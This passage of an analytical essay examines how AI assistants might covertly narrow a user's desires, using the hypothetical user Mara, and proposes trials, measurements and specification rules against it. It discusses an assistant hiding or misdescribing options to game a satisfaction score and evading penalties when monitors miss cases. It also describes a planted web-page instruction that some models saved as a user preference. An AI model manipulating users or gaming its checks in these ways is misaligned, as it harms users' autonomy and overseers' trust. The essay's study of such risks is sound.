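Ashton and Franklin object to the baseline of random recommendations that Carroll, Dragan and colleagues used, because it treats the resulting shifts in preferences as natural and ignores whether users welcome them. Judging a system by the desires of an unassisted user also ignores whether users welcome a shift.

The choice of baseline can't be neutral, but the operator can make it before launch, publish it, and also report the results against a second baseline. The rules about methods also offer some protection, because people don't need a baseline to see that the assistant described a course falsely.

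### Telling people that their desires aren't their own

If June Mara says she is happy with her clips, it seems insulting to tell her that the desire for them isn't really hers. Many people like things for reasons they don't understand. Berlin's worry about rulers who speak for people's "true" selves also applies here.

Terlazzo, in *Conceptualizing Adaptive Preferences Respectfully*, replies that the requirements should apply to the options a person has, not to the one she ends up preferring. We can then say that someone's circumstances left her with too little autonomy without calling any way of life unworthy. This helps with a closed choir, but not when every option stays open and the assistant steers her among them.

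In those cases, the operator can judge what the assistant did. If it used a forbidden method, it has to stop, tell Mara what it did, and offer to show her choirs again. She may well keep the clips. Nobody has to decide whether her love of comedy is authentic. However, Colburn (2015) argues in *Authenticity and the Third-Person Perspective* that satisfying a preference improves someone's life only if the preference has no covert explanation. If he is right, Mara's high ratings in June are poor evidence that the assistant is doing her any good.

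An operator might also be tempted to undo the damage by steering her back. In *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents*, Koralus (2025) warns against this kind of benevolent nudging. A default on a pension form is a small thing, but AI systems that frame most of a person's choices could amount to "autocomplete for life". The seriousness of this risk depends on how well nudges work, and Koralus cites an analysis that found no evidence that they do after correcting for publication bias. Unlike a pension form, however, an assistant can adjust its approach to one person every night. Koralus would rather AI asked people questions that help them think. Mara's assistant could ask what she used to like about singing and leave the answer to her.

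Koralus also sees the opposite danger, that people who face too many choices without help lose their ability to act effectively. An assistant that asked for consent before every suggestion would make Mara's evenings worse. It makes more sense for the assistant to ask rarely, about kinds of influence, and to ask about individual suggestions only when they could have large effects.

### The work of steering

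All these controls require effort from users, and those with the least self-control may need them most. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) calculates how far ahead a user must look before steering the algorithm is worth the effort. In this model, a rational part of the user decides whether to open an item, and an impulsive part decides how long she stays. The algorithm maximises the time she spends and learns from what she opens.

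Suppose that a short Spanish lesson is worth 10 to Mara and a comedy clip is worth 8, but clips hold her for four minutes and lessons for three. Enough other users prefer clips that the assistant shows them by default. To get lessons, she has to refuse a clip, which earns her nothing now and 10 from every later item. If she values each item at γ times the one before it, refusing pays when

10γ / (1 − γ) > 8 / (1 − γ)

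so γ must be above 0.8. Shirali expresses this as a horizon of 1/(1 − γ), here five items. In general, the user has to look ahead more than

r(lesson) / (r(lesson) − r(clip))

items, where r is what each is worth to her. If she is less patient than that, her best strategy is to take the clips, and the algorithm has in effect aligned her with its own goal.

A button for showing disinterest makes this easier, even if pressing it is a slight nuisance that lowers her utility by, say, 1. She can then press it and still watch just under three quarters of the clips. If she watched more, they would be worth showing again. While signaling, she gets about 0.75 × 8 − 1 = 5 instead of nothing, and the horizon she needs falls from five items to two and a half. The button works partly because pressing it is a nuisance, which lets the algorithm distinguish people who mean it from people who don't.

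Real steering is probably harder than in the model, which assumes that Mara knows what each item is worth to her and that the algorithm already understands how users like her behave. The model also keeps her interests fixed. If the assistant instead reduces her interest in Spanish until a lesson is worth 9, then by the formula she has to look nine items ahead without the button. At 8.5 she has to look 17 ahead. The longer the operator waits to ask Mara what she wants while this is happening, the further ahead she will have to look to get it.

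## Measuring whether a deployed system has changed its users' desires

The best time to ask Mara what she wants is before she first opens the assistant. To tell the assistant's effect from that of a tiring spring, the operator also needs a randomised trial:

1. Record what people want, and which options they know about, before they use the system.
2. Decide at random who gets it.
3. Keep a group without it for the whole period.
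4. Measure everybody's desires and known options again.
5. Take the system away and measure a third time.
6. Tell users how the system influenced them and ask whether they accept it.

A trial like this shows the assistant's average effect on a group, not its effect on Mara herself.

| Measurement | Conception it informs | What the operator learns |
|---|---|---|
| Desires before and after use | Desire satisfaction | Whether users are satisfied by their original standards or only by their new ones |
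| Known options before and after use | Opportunity set | Whether users can still find what is open to them |
| Desires after removal | Non-domination | Whether leaving the system ends the operator's influence |
| Acceptance after disclosure | Autonomy of process | Whether users accept how their desires changed |

The unexposed group is the baseline for these comparisons, and for an influence budget if the operator has one. The third row covers only part of non-domination, because a survey of users can't establish who can change the ranking weights.

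### Asking about desires

Operators already have engagement data, but it is a poor measure of what users want. What Mara watches depends partly on what the assistant ranks first, so an operator that used her viewing to measure her desires would partly be measuring the effect of its own ranking.

Engagement also doesn't distinguish between liking and wanting, which psychologists treat as separate. Liking is the pleasure someone gets from an experience, and wanting is the drive to seek it out again. They usually go together, but a heavy smoker can crave cigarettes he barely enjoys. A survey should therefore ask about both. For wanting, it could borrow wording from the questionnaire in *How AI Companionship Develops* (2025), which asks people whether they feel a growing urge to use their AI companion and whether they would become restless if they weren't allowed to.

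In the survey, Mara would report what she would like to do in the next month, how much she wants each thing, and whether she would like to want anything more or less. She would also report what she thinks is available, such as whether she knows of a choir taking new singers, because the log doesn't show whether she has lost interest or given up hope.

Because asking about a preference can help create it, every group should get the same questions in the same order. The operator can also survey some people only at the end, to check whether the first survey changed anyone's preferences. It can add a choice with something at stake, such as letting each participant choose between a free singing lesson and a free month of a video service.

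Even after launch, an operator can survey new users when they register, then put a random half of them on a waiting list.

### Why users can't pick their own group

When people choose whether to use a system, its users will differ from non-users in other ways too. Before the experiment by Gauthier and colleagues, 24 percent of the participants were using X's chronological feed, which they had to select. They were slightly older than the others, more likely to have been to college (63 percent against 56) and more likely to use X for hard news. Simply comparing the two groups' opinions would have mixed the effect of the feed with the effects of such differences.

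*Causal Inference Struggles with Agency on Online Platforms* (2021) examines this problem with experiments at Twitter. In each one, a control group never received some feature, such as algorithmic notifications, while a treatment group received it by default and could turn it off. Comparing the two whole groups is sound, but comparing people who kept the feature with those who turned it off is a poor substitute, even though it uses the same data and doesn't require the platform to withhold the feature from anyone.

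Self-selection can also return after random assignment. About 85 percent of participants in the X experiment said they had used their assigned feed always or most of the time. Dropping the rest would leave only people willing to comply, so the main analysis has to compare all participants by assigned group, whichever feed they used.

Randomising individuals isn't always enough. *Reranking Social Media Feeds* (2024), a guide for researchers who reorder people's feeds without the platform's help, warns that this method can't test effects that appear only when a whole connected group changes together. Suppose Mara's assistant steers so many people away from singing that the local choir folds. The unexposed group loses the choir too, so the trial understates the damage. The operator would have to randomise whole towns to detect this.

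### How many people a trial needs

Suppose that 25 percent of people without the assistant name videos as what they most want in the evening, and the operator wants to be able to detect a rise to 32 percent among people with it. It accepts a 5 percent risk of finding a difference when there is none (5 percent significance) and wants an 80 percent chance of finding this one if it exists (80 percent power). For two equal groups, the usual approximation is

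n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

where n is the number of people in each group, p₁ and p₂ are the two shares, and 1.96 and 0.84 come from the chosen significance and power. This gives

n ≈ 7.85 × (0.1875 + 0.2176) / 0.0049 ≈ 650

The trial needs about 650 people per group, or 1,300 in all, who stay until the end. If only 85 percent of the exposed group use the assistant, the expected difference shrinks from 7 points to about 6, and the trial needs about 890 people per group.

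Halving the size of an effect roughly quadruples the number of users needed to detect it. Detecting a rise of 2 points, from 25 to 27 percent, takes about 7,500 people per group. This matters if a system changes only a few users. The model trained by Williams and colleagues, for example, gave harmful advice mainly to the 2 percent of users who rewarded it. An operator that suspects such a pattern should decide before the trial which kinds of user to examine separately, and recruit more of them.

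### Emotional support from an AI

Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, studied whether talking to an AI affects whom people want to talk to next. In two experiments, participants recalled an emotional experience and said whether they would rather discuss it with an AI or with another participant. The researchers then randomly assigned them to a five-minute text chat with one or the other. Afterwards, 70.1 percent of those assigned to an AI chose an AI for their next emotional conversation, compared with 45.5 percent of those assigned to a human.

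Because assignment was random, this is good evidence that the chat affected the choice, but it doesn't show that talking to the AI increased people's preference for an AI. By the study's own counts, about 68 percent of the AI group and about 62 percent of the human group preferred an AI before they talked to anyone. That share barely changed in the AI group but fell by about 17 points in the human group. These figures are rough because the question changed slightly between the two surveys. Still, most of the gap seems to come from people who talked to a stranger and found the stranger less judgmental than they had expected. A comparison group that talks to a person is also being influenced, so it can't serve as an unexposed group.

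A longer study, run with OpenAI, asked people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. Among the 981 people analyzed, the share who would choose AI for discussing personal issues rose from 25.4 to 31.9 percent, while the share who would choose a human fell from 82.1 to 76.5 percent (people could choose both).

Everyone in this study used ChatGPT, so something else that month could have caused the overall rise. But the researchers also assigned topics at random, which gives a better comparison.

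| Assigned topic | Would choose AI at the start | Would choose AI after 28 days | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% | 43.2% | +11.6 |
| Open-ended | 24.9% | 34.4% | +9.5 |
| Non-personal | 20.2% | 19.0% | −1.2 |

News about AI, or a gloomy month, should have affected all three groups. Since the non-personal group hardly changed, the subject of the conversations probably mattered. The study can't show how people would have changed without ChatGPT.

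The first column is a little worrying because the personal group started 11 points above the non-personal one, and random assignment should produce groups that start out similar. The study enrolled 2,539 people and analysed 39 percent of them, so the gap may reflect who stayed. Shi and colleagues adjusted for initial preferences, which helps but can't correct for every difference between those who stayed and those who left. With similar losses, Mara's operator would have to enroll about 1,700 people per group to finish with 650.

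The study also relied on what people said they would do. Nobody checked whom they called after a bad day, and nobody asked them again a few months after the daily chats ended.

### Liking less, wanting more

Separate measures of liking and wanting can reveal a change that a single satisfaction score would miss. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), Kirk, Davidson and colleagues asked 2,028 British adults to talk to an AI every weekday for four weeks. They made the model warmer or colder by adding a fixed pattern, called a steering vector, to its internal activity, and randomly assigned each participant to one of five settings. At the warmest setting, the model joked, claimed to have feelings and showed an interest in the relationship, while at the coldest it was formal and distant.

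| Measure, on a 0–100 scale | Warm versions minus cold versions | Change over the month |
|---|---|---|
| How engaging the AI was | +7.4 | The difference shrank from 11 points to 4 |
| Feeling understood by it | +10.3 | Fell for everyone, faster with warm versions |
| Sadness when conversations ended | +6.0 | Rose for everyone, faster with warm versions |
| Intention to seek AI companionship | +5.8 | Measured only at the start and end |

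People found the warm versions less engaging over time, yet became sadder about parting from them. Users rated the warm versions no more helpful than the cold ones, and the warm versions had no detectable effect on loneliness, depression or general wellbeing. A short follow-up can mislead an operator here, because a one-day test would have shown the warm versions' biggest advantage in engagement and none of the later decline.

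The researchers also tested attachment through behaviour. At the end, participants could spend extra time saying goodbye to the AI, and 44 percent did. The odds of doing so were twice as high as in a separate group who had talked to the AI only once, a month earlier. But the researchers hadn't assigned people to the two groups at random, so the comparison is only suggestive.

Kirk and colleagues classified 23.0 percent of participants as showing signs of dependency because they wanted the AI more over time while liking it less. But about a quarter of people would have landed in that category if liking and wanting had each risen or fallen at random. Comparing versions of the AI is more informative. For every 23 people who got a warm version instead of a cold one, about one more showed the pattern.

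This design separates the effects of a warm AI from those of a cold one, but every participant in the main trial used some AI. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) comes closer to including an unexposed group. For three weeks, its participants either chatted with Replika, a companion app, or did another activity. The other activity keeps the time commitment similar, so that the effect of having a daily task isn't mistaken for an effect of the chatbot.

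### Taking the system away

If users' desires return to the baseline soon after they lose access to the system, the system was probably sustaining a habit. If they don't, its influence has continued after use ended, and a right to leave protects users less than it seems to.

Experiments with social media feeds show how hard the removal step is to interpret. During the 2020 American election, researchers working with Meta replaced some Facebook and Instagram users' algorithmic feeds with chronological ones and detected no effect on their political attitudes. The algorithm may never have influenced those attitudes, or its influence may have continued after the switch. Gauthier and colleagues suggest that people still see posts in the chronological feed from accounts they followed because of the algorithm.

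Researchers running an experiment on X recorded what participants would have seen on the chronological feed. For people who had spent seven weeks on the algorithmic feed, the chronological feed contained 60 percent more posts by conservative accounts than for people who had stayed off the algorithm. Switching back would therefore have left much of the algorithm's influence in place. Only 599 people supplied feed data at the end, so the size of this effect is uncertain. Participants had also chosen the feed they started on, and those who started on different feeds may have differed in ways the researchers couldn't measure.

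The same problem affects the choice of an unexposed group. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023) points out that a chronological feed gradually comes to reflect the algorithm's past recommendations. Long-standing users who turn the ranking off therefore still count as exposed.

*Lower Quantity, Higher Quality* (2024) randomly assigned X users to either the algorithmic or the chronological feed, and later switched each person to the other. An operator using the same design can compare people who had the algorithmic feed first with people who had it second. If the order makes a difference, something probably carried over from the first period to the second.

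The cleanest test of Mara's assistant would remove the whole assistant, including its list of past favourites, rather than just turn off the ranking. Total removal can have effects that a change of feed doesn't. In 2018, people whom researchers paid to leave Facebook altogether became less politically polarised.

Removing an AI companion can also hurt its users. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) reviews how users reacted on Reddit when Replika withdrew its erotic roleplay feature. They expressed more sadness than people did after OpenAI's move from GPT-4 to GPT-5, and were more likely to say that their companion's personality had disappeared completely. In another study, Replika users expected to mourn their companion more than any other technology, though less than a beloved pet.

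If the third measurement is taken only on the day after removal, it may pick up grief or restlessness instead of settled desires. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, sadness about parting rose mostly in the last week, when people knew they were about to lose daily access. Mara's operator should therefore measure later too, and could ask after a week and again after three months. It should also tell users at the outset that the assistant will be removed, and let anyone who is struggling leave the trial and keep the assistant.

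### Telling users what happened

The disclosure step comes last because telling people about an influence can change what they want. If the operator told Mara in May that the assistant had been hiding choirs from her, her June answers would partly reflect her annoyance.

*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) has a good model for this step. Participants picked a book after talking to an AI that could promote sponsored titles, and could keep the book or take a cash bonus. The researchers then told them which books were sponsored and asked them to choose again. This is better than asking whether they minded, because people who changed their answer had to give up the book or the cash.

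But someone can keep the book and still resent being tricked. The operator therefore needs to ask Mara whether she wants to see choirs on her list again. To learn what she thinks of how her desires changed, it also needs to ask separately whether it was acceptable to remove the choirs without telling her.

The answer may also depend on how much the operator discloses. In one experiment in *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026), researchers warned writers about different side effects of letting an AI rewrite their paragraphs. One warning mentioned only the changes writers minded least, such as seeming clearer. Another mentioned the changes they minded most, seeming more politically extreme and less open to changing their minds. An operator that gave Mara only the first kind of warning could say it had disclosed the influence and she had accepted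 it, so the disclosure has to include the effects users are most likely to object to.

Even after full disclosure, users may approve of an assistant's methods only because those methods changed them, like the father in Pettigrew's example, whose new love for his child made him approve of the manipulation behind it. To help detect this, the operator can describe the same methods to the unexposed group, who never used the assistant, and ask whether they would accept them. If 80 percent of users approve and only 30 percent of non-users do, the assistant has probably either changed users' attitudes to its methods or taught them something about those methods through use. The operator can also compare users' answers with what they said in January they would accept.

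### Learning or narrowing

People also drop interests because they find out more about them. If Mara goes to a rehearsal, hates it, and never wants to sing again, she wants fewer things, but nobody has tampered with her desires. A trial that counted every lost interest as narrowing would penalise an assistant for sending her to the rehearsal.

The emotional-support experiments show how learning can look like a change in taste. After five minutes with an AI, people rated its support about one point higher on a seven-point scale than they had expected. Those who had originally wanted a human rated it about as highly as people who preferred an AI had expected to. Part of any shift towards AI may therefore be people correcting a low estimate. The researchers could see this because they had asked about beliefs separately from choices. The change in preference reported in the 28-day study can't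 be separated into corrected estimates and changed tastes.

Asking about beliefs isn't enough, because a belief can change for bad reasons. Mara may have come to believe, falsely, that the Spanish course is always full. The operator should check whether users' new beliefs are true and whether they rest on anything more than the assistant's word. It could also give a third group the same facts on a printed sheet, without the assistant. If interest in Spanish falls from 40 to 35 percent in that group and from 40 to 22 percent among users, accurate information probably explains about 5 points of the users' 18-point drop, and something else about the assistant explains the other 13.

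It also matters whether new desires replace old ones or join them. In the 28-day study, the share choosing AI rose by 6.5 percentage points and the share choosing a human fell by 5.6. On average, people seem to have replaced human confidants with AI instead of adding AI alongside them. This doesn't reduce the number of things they want, but it would matter to their friends.

### Evidence from ordinary conversations

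Trials are slow, but an operator already has millions of conversations it can study. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) searched 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude, from one week in December 2025, for what they call disempowerment. By this they mean that a person's beliefs become inaccurate, or their value judgments or actions stop reflecting their own values.

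One model first filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. A stronger model then rated the rest from "none" to "severe" for each of the three problems, and summarised the patterns without showing the researchers any user's text. Since a transcript seldom reveals a person's real values, the ratings mostly measure the potential for harm. For example, an assistant that confirms a user's belief that the government is plotting against him would get a severe rating for distorting reality.

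Severe cases of this kind were the most common of the three, at 0.076 percent of conversations. At 100 million conversations a day, that would be 76,000. Moderate and severe cases together made up about 8 percent of conversations on relationships and lifestyle, but less than 1 percent of those on software. The researchers also looked for signs that harm had occurred. Users had apparently adopted a distorted belief in 0.048 percent of conversations, and had acted against their own values in 0.018 percent, for instance by sending a message that Claude wrote and then regretting it.

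These rates are rough. The stronger model's ratings were within one level of a human's more than 95 percent of the time, which is a loose standard on a four-level scale. Because the events are so rare, a few mistakes can also change the rates a lot. If the model wrongly gave one harmless conversation in 2,000 a severe rating, that would add 0.05 percentage points to the measured rate.

In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment got a higher share of thumbs up than average, probably because users were getting what they asked for. They often wanted Claude to confirm a suspicion, judge a partner or write a whole message, and they rated the answer before experiencing its consequences. The ratings fit this explanation. They were below average when users showed signs of having acted against their values, often with regret,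 but above average when users had apparently adopted a false belief, presumably because they didn't know it was false. Sharma and colleagues also allow that some people may like to defer. The ratings don't prove that people prefer to be disempowered, because nobody saw how the same users would have rated a different answer.

The main limit for measuring narrowing is that the researchers saw each conversation in isolation. A transcript doesn't show what the user wanted before she started using Claude, or a month later. If Mara's assistant mentions choirs a little less every week, the researchers could still rate every conversation "none". Logs are more useful for choosing whom to study in a trial, such as people who ask for relationship advice, than as a substitute for one.

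### Testing what an assistant leaves out

The fourth step includes checking which options people know about, and this can start with testing the system itself. *Remembered as Brief* (Cahyono, 2026) asked five models the same 100 everyday questions, changing only what each model had stored about the user. In one scenario, a user with an attached garage asks where to put a generator out of the rain. The answer should include a warning about carbon monoxide.

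When memory held only the relevant facts, 4 to 16 percent of answers left out something critical. Adding the line "Prefers short, simple answers" raised this share for every model, from 4 to 14 percent for Claude Haiku 5.5 and from 16 to 64 percent for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. Between 78 and 96 percent of the incomplete answers gave no hint that anything was missing. Much of the loss came from answers being shorter, but some short answers still included the critical warning.

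When a web page contained a line telling AI assistants that the user wanted very short answers and no warnings, Gemini and DeepSeek V4 Pro saved this as the user's own preference every time. Gemini then left out something critical in 93 percent of later answers, and DeepSeek V4 Pro did so in 84 percent. Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna were unaffected.

Stored preferences also led the models to make choices that should have been the user's. Twenty of the questions, such as whether to take a train or a plane with small children, had no right answer without knowing the user's priorities. With neutral memory, the models almost never just picked an option. With the stored wish for short answers, Gemini did so in 38 percent of cases and DeepSeek in 33 percent. With the planted line, Gemini did so in 80 percent and DeepSeek in 95 percent.

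Asking a model to admit when it had left something out revealed most gaps but restored only some of the missing content. A two-step method generally worked better. The model first listed what the user must know, without looking at her profile, and then wrote the short answer around that list. When users had asked for simplicity, this method cut DeepSeek's incomplete answers from 47 to 19 percent, while only asking it to admit omissions cut them to 31 percent.

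Mara's operator can run the same test in an afternoon. It asks the assistant for Tuesday evening ideas a few hundred times, with and without the stored note "prefers clips on weekdays", and counts how often the assistant suggests the choir. If the assistant stops suggesting the choir when the note is included, memory could narrow what Mara wants this way, but the operator still needs the trial to find out whether it does.

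Cahyono didn't test human readers either. Another model played the user and made a plan from each answer. The omissions barely affected its plans because it could fill most gaps from its own knowledge. Mara may well know about carbon monoxide, but if an answer leaves out a choir she has never heard of, she can't supply its name.

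## Writing the criteria into a specification and auditing it

A test can show that the assistant has stopped suggesting the choir, but this counts as a failure only if someone has written a requirement that it keep doing so. AI developers put such requirements in a specification, a document that describes how a system should behave and guides its training and testing. To write one for Mara's assistant, the operator has to reconcile four conceptions of freedom that conflict on her four cases.

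| Action | Desire satisfaction | Open options | Non-domination | Autonomy of process |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 50% | 1 bit | Complies | Complies |
| Open the choir | 75% | 1.58 bits | Complies | Complies |
| Covertly end her interest in choir and Spanish | 100% | 1 bit | Breaks the rule, except perhaps by reordering the list | Breaks the rule |
| Help her stop wanting videos, at her request | 33% | 1 bit | Complies if she can call it off | Complies |

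The satisfaction column uses Mara's current desires. The non-domination column assumes a rule against using unchecked power against her. The autonomy column assumes a rule that the assistant may use only the kinds of influence she accepted in January.

Scoring the assistant on desire satisfaction rewards covert narrowing and penalises the help Mara asked for. Scoring it on open options neither rewards nor penalises covert narrowing, and permits the help. The two rules penalise covert narrowing and permit the help, but they rate an assistant that gets her into the choir no higher than one that does nothing. The operator therefore needs a score to make the assistant useful, and rules to stop it from raising the score by changing what Mara wants.

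### Combining the criteria

Feeds already combine many signals in a weighted sum, so an operator will probably try that first. Suppose the assistant earns w points for Mara's share of satisfied desires and one point for each bit of open options, and loses a point if it uses a kind of influence she hasn't accepted:

score = w · (share satisfied) + (open options in bits) − (1 if it breaks the rule on influence)

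The table adds a fifth action, in which the assistant gets Mara into the choir and covertly talks her out of Spanish.

| Action | w = 1 | w = 5 | w = 5, with the rule as a constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 1.50 | 3.50 | 3.50 |
| Open the choir | 2.33 | 5.33 | 5.33 |
| Covertly end her interest in choir and Spanish | 1.00 | 5.00 | Not allowed |
| Open the choir and covertly end her interest in Spanish | 1.58 | 5.58 | Not allowed |
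| Help her stop wanting videos, at her request | 1.33 | 2.67 | 2.67 |

When w is 1, the assistant does best by opening the choir and leaving her desires alone. When w is 5, it does best by also talking her out of Spanish. Doing so raises the share of her desires that are satisfied from 75 to 100 percent, which adds 0.25w points, but it also subtracts one point, so it is a net gain whenever w is above 4.

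A bigger penalty helps less than it seems to. With a penalty of 10 points, the assistant gains from talking her out of Spanish on a single evening only if w is above 40. But her satisfaction counts every evening, so if the penalty applies only once and w is 5, the assistant gains 1.25 points a night and recovers the 10 points in eight nights. If monitors catch only one case in ten, the expected penalty is back to one point.

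A strict priority order uses each criterion only to break ties in the ones above it. Putting options above satisfaction isn't enough to protect Mara. The Spanish class is full, so talking her out of it leaves her options tied at 1.58 bits, and satisfaction then breaks the tie in favour of doing so. Exact ties are also rare with real measurements, so the lower criteria would seldom matter. If each clip counts as an option, listing one more would take priority over finding the sonata recording that Mara asked for. If the operator puts autonomy first and measures it by how little the assistant influences her, the assistant will do nothing.

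An objective bounded by constraints works better. The assistant gets the highest score it can, but only from actions that break no rule. Both kinds of covert narrowing drop out of the last column, and no value of w brings them back. (A priority order with a yes-or-no rule at the top and a single score below it comes to the same thing.)

Constraints have their own weaknesses. An influence budget doesn't penalize the assistant until it reaches the limit, so the assistant has a reason to use the whole budget. Like penalties, constraints also depend on detecting violations, and the booking filter that Williams and colleagues tested missed the subtler trick. Rules are most likely to hold if a program can check them before Mara sees the list.

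The constraint permits the assistant to help with videos, but the assistant still scores 0.83 points less for helping than for ignoring her. Training on that score would teach it to avoid the subject, so the operator has to change the score as well.

### A specification for Mara's assistant

A short specification could read:

1. Score suggestions by how far they help with what the user said she wanted before she started, and with what she has asked for since.
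2. Give extra credit for options that she could take up and would find if she looked.
3. Use only kinds of influence that she has accepted, and never hide or misdescribe an option in order to change what she wants.
4. If she asks for help in wanting something less, give it, and stop when she says so.
5. Nobody may change these rules or the weights behind them without telling her and an outside auditor who can block the change.

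The score in the opening items comes from desire satisfaction and open options. The limits on influence come from autonomy of process, and the auditor's veto comes from non-domination. The specification includes a duty to help because an assistant could obey every other rule and still ignore a smoker who wants to quit.

Using January's desires removes the reward for covert narrowing, and counting requests fixes the problem with the videos. If her request counts as a fifth item, ignoring it still gives 40 percent, but helping now gives 60 percent, because the videos on her January list stay open and she also gets what she asked for. With w set to 5, helping scores 4 and ignoring her scores 3.

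Counting requests creates a new incentive for the assistant to prompt her to ask for things that are easy to supply, so a request should earn credit only if she raised the subject herself.

The operator can turn much of the rule on influence into checks that a program can run. The program can check that every interest Mara named in January appears on her list at least once a fortnight unless she removes it, that each course description comes from the college, and that the assistant logs each option it drops, with the reason. These checks won't catch the assistant using a slightly warmer adjective for the videos, so a person still has to read what it writes.

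### When a user asks to have options hidden

Suppose Mara tells the assistant in March to keep comedy clips off her list, then asks for one at half past ten one night. Hiding the clips would count as a loss of freedom if we only counted her options, but the specification allows it because she requested it. The specification doesn't determine what the assistant should do when her new request conflicts with her earlier one.

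OpenAI covers a very similar case in the October 2026 version of its Model Spec, the public description of how it wants its models to behave. A user has told the model to stop him from ordering sweets on impulse, and later he asks for a chocolate lava cake. According to Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions*, the model should ask him once and then order the cake if he confirms the exception. If he wants cupcakes for his child's class, it should order them without asking, because he wasn't worried about that kind of purchase.

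The principle is that a person's later instruction overrides his earlier one, though here he has to say so explicitly. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the blogger thezvi accepts this as a workable rule but thinks people should be able to set a stronger lock on their own instructions, one that at least takes considerable effort to undo.

That criticism seems right for cravings. In Pettit's example, the friend who holds the key to the alcohol cupboard waits twenty-four hours before giving it back, whereas a single question delays Mara by a few seconds. If the question stops her on half the nights when she would otherwise give in, she has 0.51 bits of power on Heitzig and Potham's measure. She would have 0.12 bits without a lock, and 1 bit with a lock that she sets each morning and that always works.

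A long lock also has drawbacks, since Mara might be home with flu and want something silly to watch. She should choose the notice period when she sets the lock, up to a limit of perhaps a week. The operator shouldn't choose the period, because it could then make its own videos easy to unlock and everything else hard.

The assistant also has to hide only what Mara asked it to hide. Cahyono found that a stored wish for short answers led models to drop safety warnings. An assistant could apply "no comedy clips" too broadly in the same way and stop mentioning the comedy night at the pub. A page listing everything hidden, and a search that still finds it, would let Mara notice the mistake.

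### When a user asks to want less of everything

Suppose Mara reads Epictetus, decides that her desires make her miserable, and asks the assistant to help her lose all of them, including the desire to run. Nobody has pushed her into this, and she knows which methods the assistant will use.

Her options stay open throughout, and both rules permit the help. Oddly, her current satisfaction rises to 100 percent if she gives up the choir and Spanish, and it becomes undefined (zero divided by zero) if she eventually wants nothing.

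In a passage of the Model Spec that thezvi quotes, OpenAI warns that a model which "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" undermines human agency. An operator may also be tempted to decide that a user can't really mean what she says. GPT may point out consequences that a user has overlooked and help him reflect, but it shouldn't treat its prediction of his eventual decision as one he has already made. Forethought's *Desired behaviour for AI advising humans on important decisions* proposes similar text for specifications, in which the AI advises rather than decides and often asks clarifying questions first.

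So the assistant should ask Mara why she wants this. Losing interest in nearly everything is a main symptom of depression, and a depressed person might well find the Stoics persuasive. The assistant can't diagnose her, but it can openly raise the possibility of depression and suggest that she talk to a doctor or a friend first.

If she still wants help losing all her desires, it needs a different safeguard from the help with videos. A stop button protects her less as the help succeeds, because she may lose the wish to object along with her other desires. A woman who loses only her taste for videos still has other desires that could lead her to stop the help. It would be safer for the help to end each month unless she renews it. The assistant could also work on one interest at a time and keep her January list in case she wants it back.

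Renewing a philosophy every month takes a Stoic one sentence, and she loses little if she forgets, though she might find the requirement absurd. The operator should also keep her ratings out of training, because contented users who ask for almost nothing are cheap to serve, and the assistant shouldn't learn to produce more of them.

### What developers have written

OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced a Model Spec reorganised around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI treats faithfulness as the foundation and describes it as helping people pursue what matters to them, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). This is a thoughtful version of the desire-satisfaction conception, since it considers what people value as well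 as their literal instructions. But the description doesn't specify which desires count if the model has changed them, as in the case of Mara, to whom comedy clips are what matters by June.

OpenAI defines facilitating human agency as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. The ability to act falls under open options, and understanding and choosing fall under autonomy of process. An assistant could strengthen all three within a very small range, for example by helping Mara understand, compare and find comedy clips.

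The passages on memory deal more directly with covert narrowing. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) reports that when GPT helps someone compare job offers, it may use a priority the person mentioned earlier, such as predictable hours, if it makes the assumption visible and lets the person correct it. A user who once described himself as a committed Democrat should get both sides of a Supreme Court ruling unless he asks for a partisan account. OpenAI adds that users should never have to wonder whether they would have got a better answer without personalisation.

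These passages mostly express autonomy of process, with some non-domination in the user's power to correct the model. By the standard of the job example, Mara's assistant would have to tell her that clips are at the top because of a stored note, and let her delete the note. An auditor can check the promise about personalisation by asking the same questions with memory on and off. A harder case is one where the assistant shows Mara every option and gives the stored note as its reason, but still puts clips first for months. That case would make a more useful example than many of the new ones. thezvi complains that several considerations already settle their answers, so they don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases.

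OpenAI also addresses its own commercial interest. Clubic reports that OpenAI doesn't want GPT to push a paid plan on a free user who says he is short of money and needs only coding tips and help with his emails. In March, OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* stated a broader intention to optimise for users' benefit, not for revenue or for time on the site that doesn't benefit them. Of all these passages, this comes closest to the source of the narrowing incentive because it concerns what OpenAI trains for. But this is only an intention, and OpenAI trained GPT-4o to flatter people without intending to. Someone has to examine the reward signals to find out whether the incentive exists.

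By the standard of non-domination, the Model Spec protects users from app developers better than it protects them from OpenAI. OpenAI writes the document and sets the boundaries, developers direct their apps within those boundaries, and users direct the model within the limits set by both. OpenAI invites the public to comment on the values, but this gives nobody the power to stop a change.

Microsoft AI's draft *Humanist AI Code of Conduct* combines two of the methods compared above. It puts absolute constraints first, then the policies of the business running the model, then the individual user's preferences, according to Digital Trends' *Microsoft’s new AI rulebook puts human control above everything else*. A model that can't finish a task without breaking a rule has to fail the task. This is how a constraint should work, but ranking business policies above user preferences gives Mara little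 protection from a business that wants her to watch more clips.

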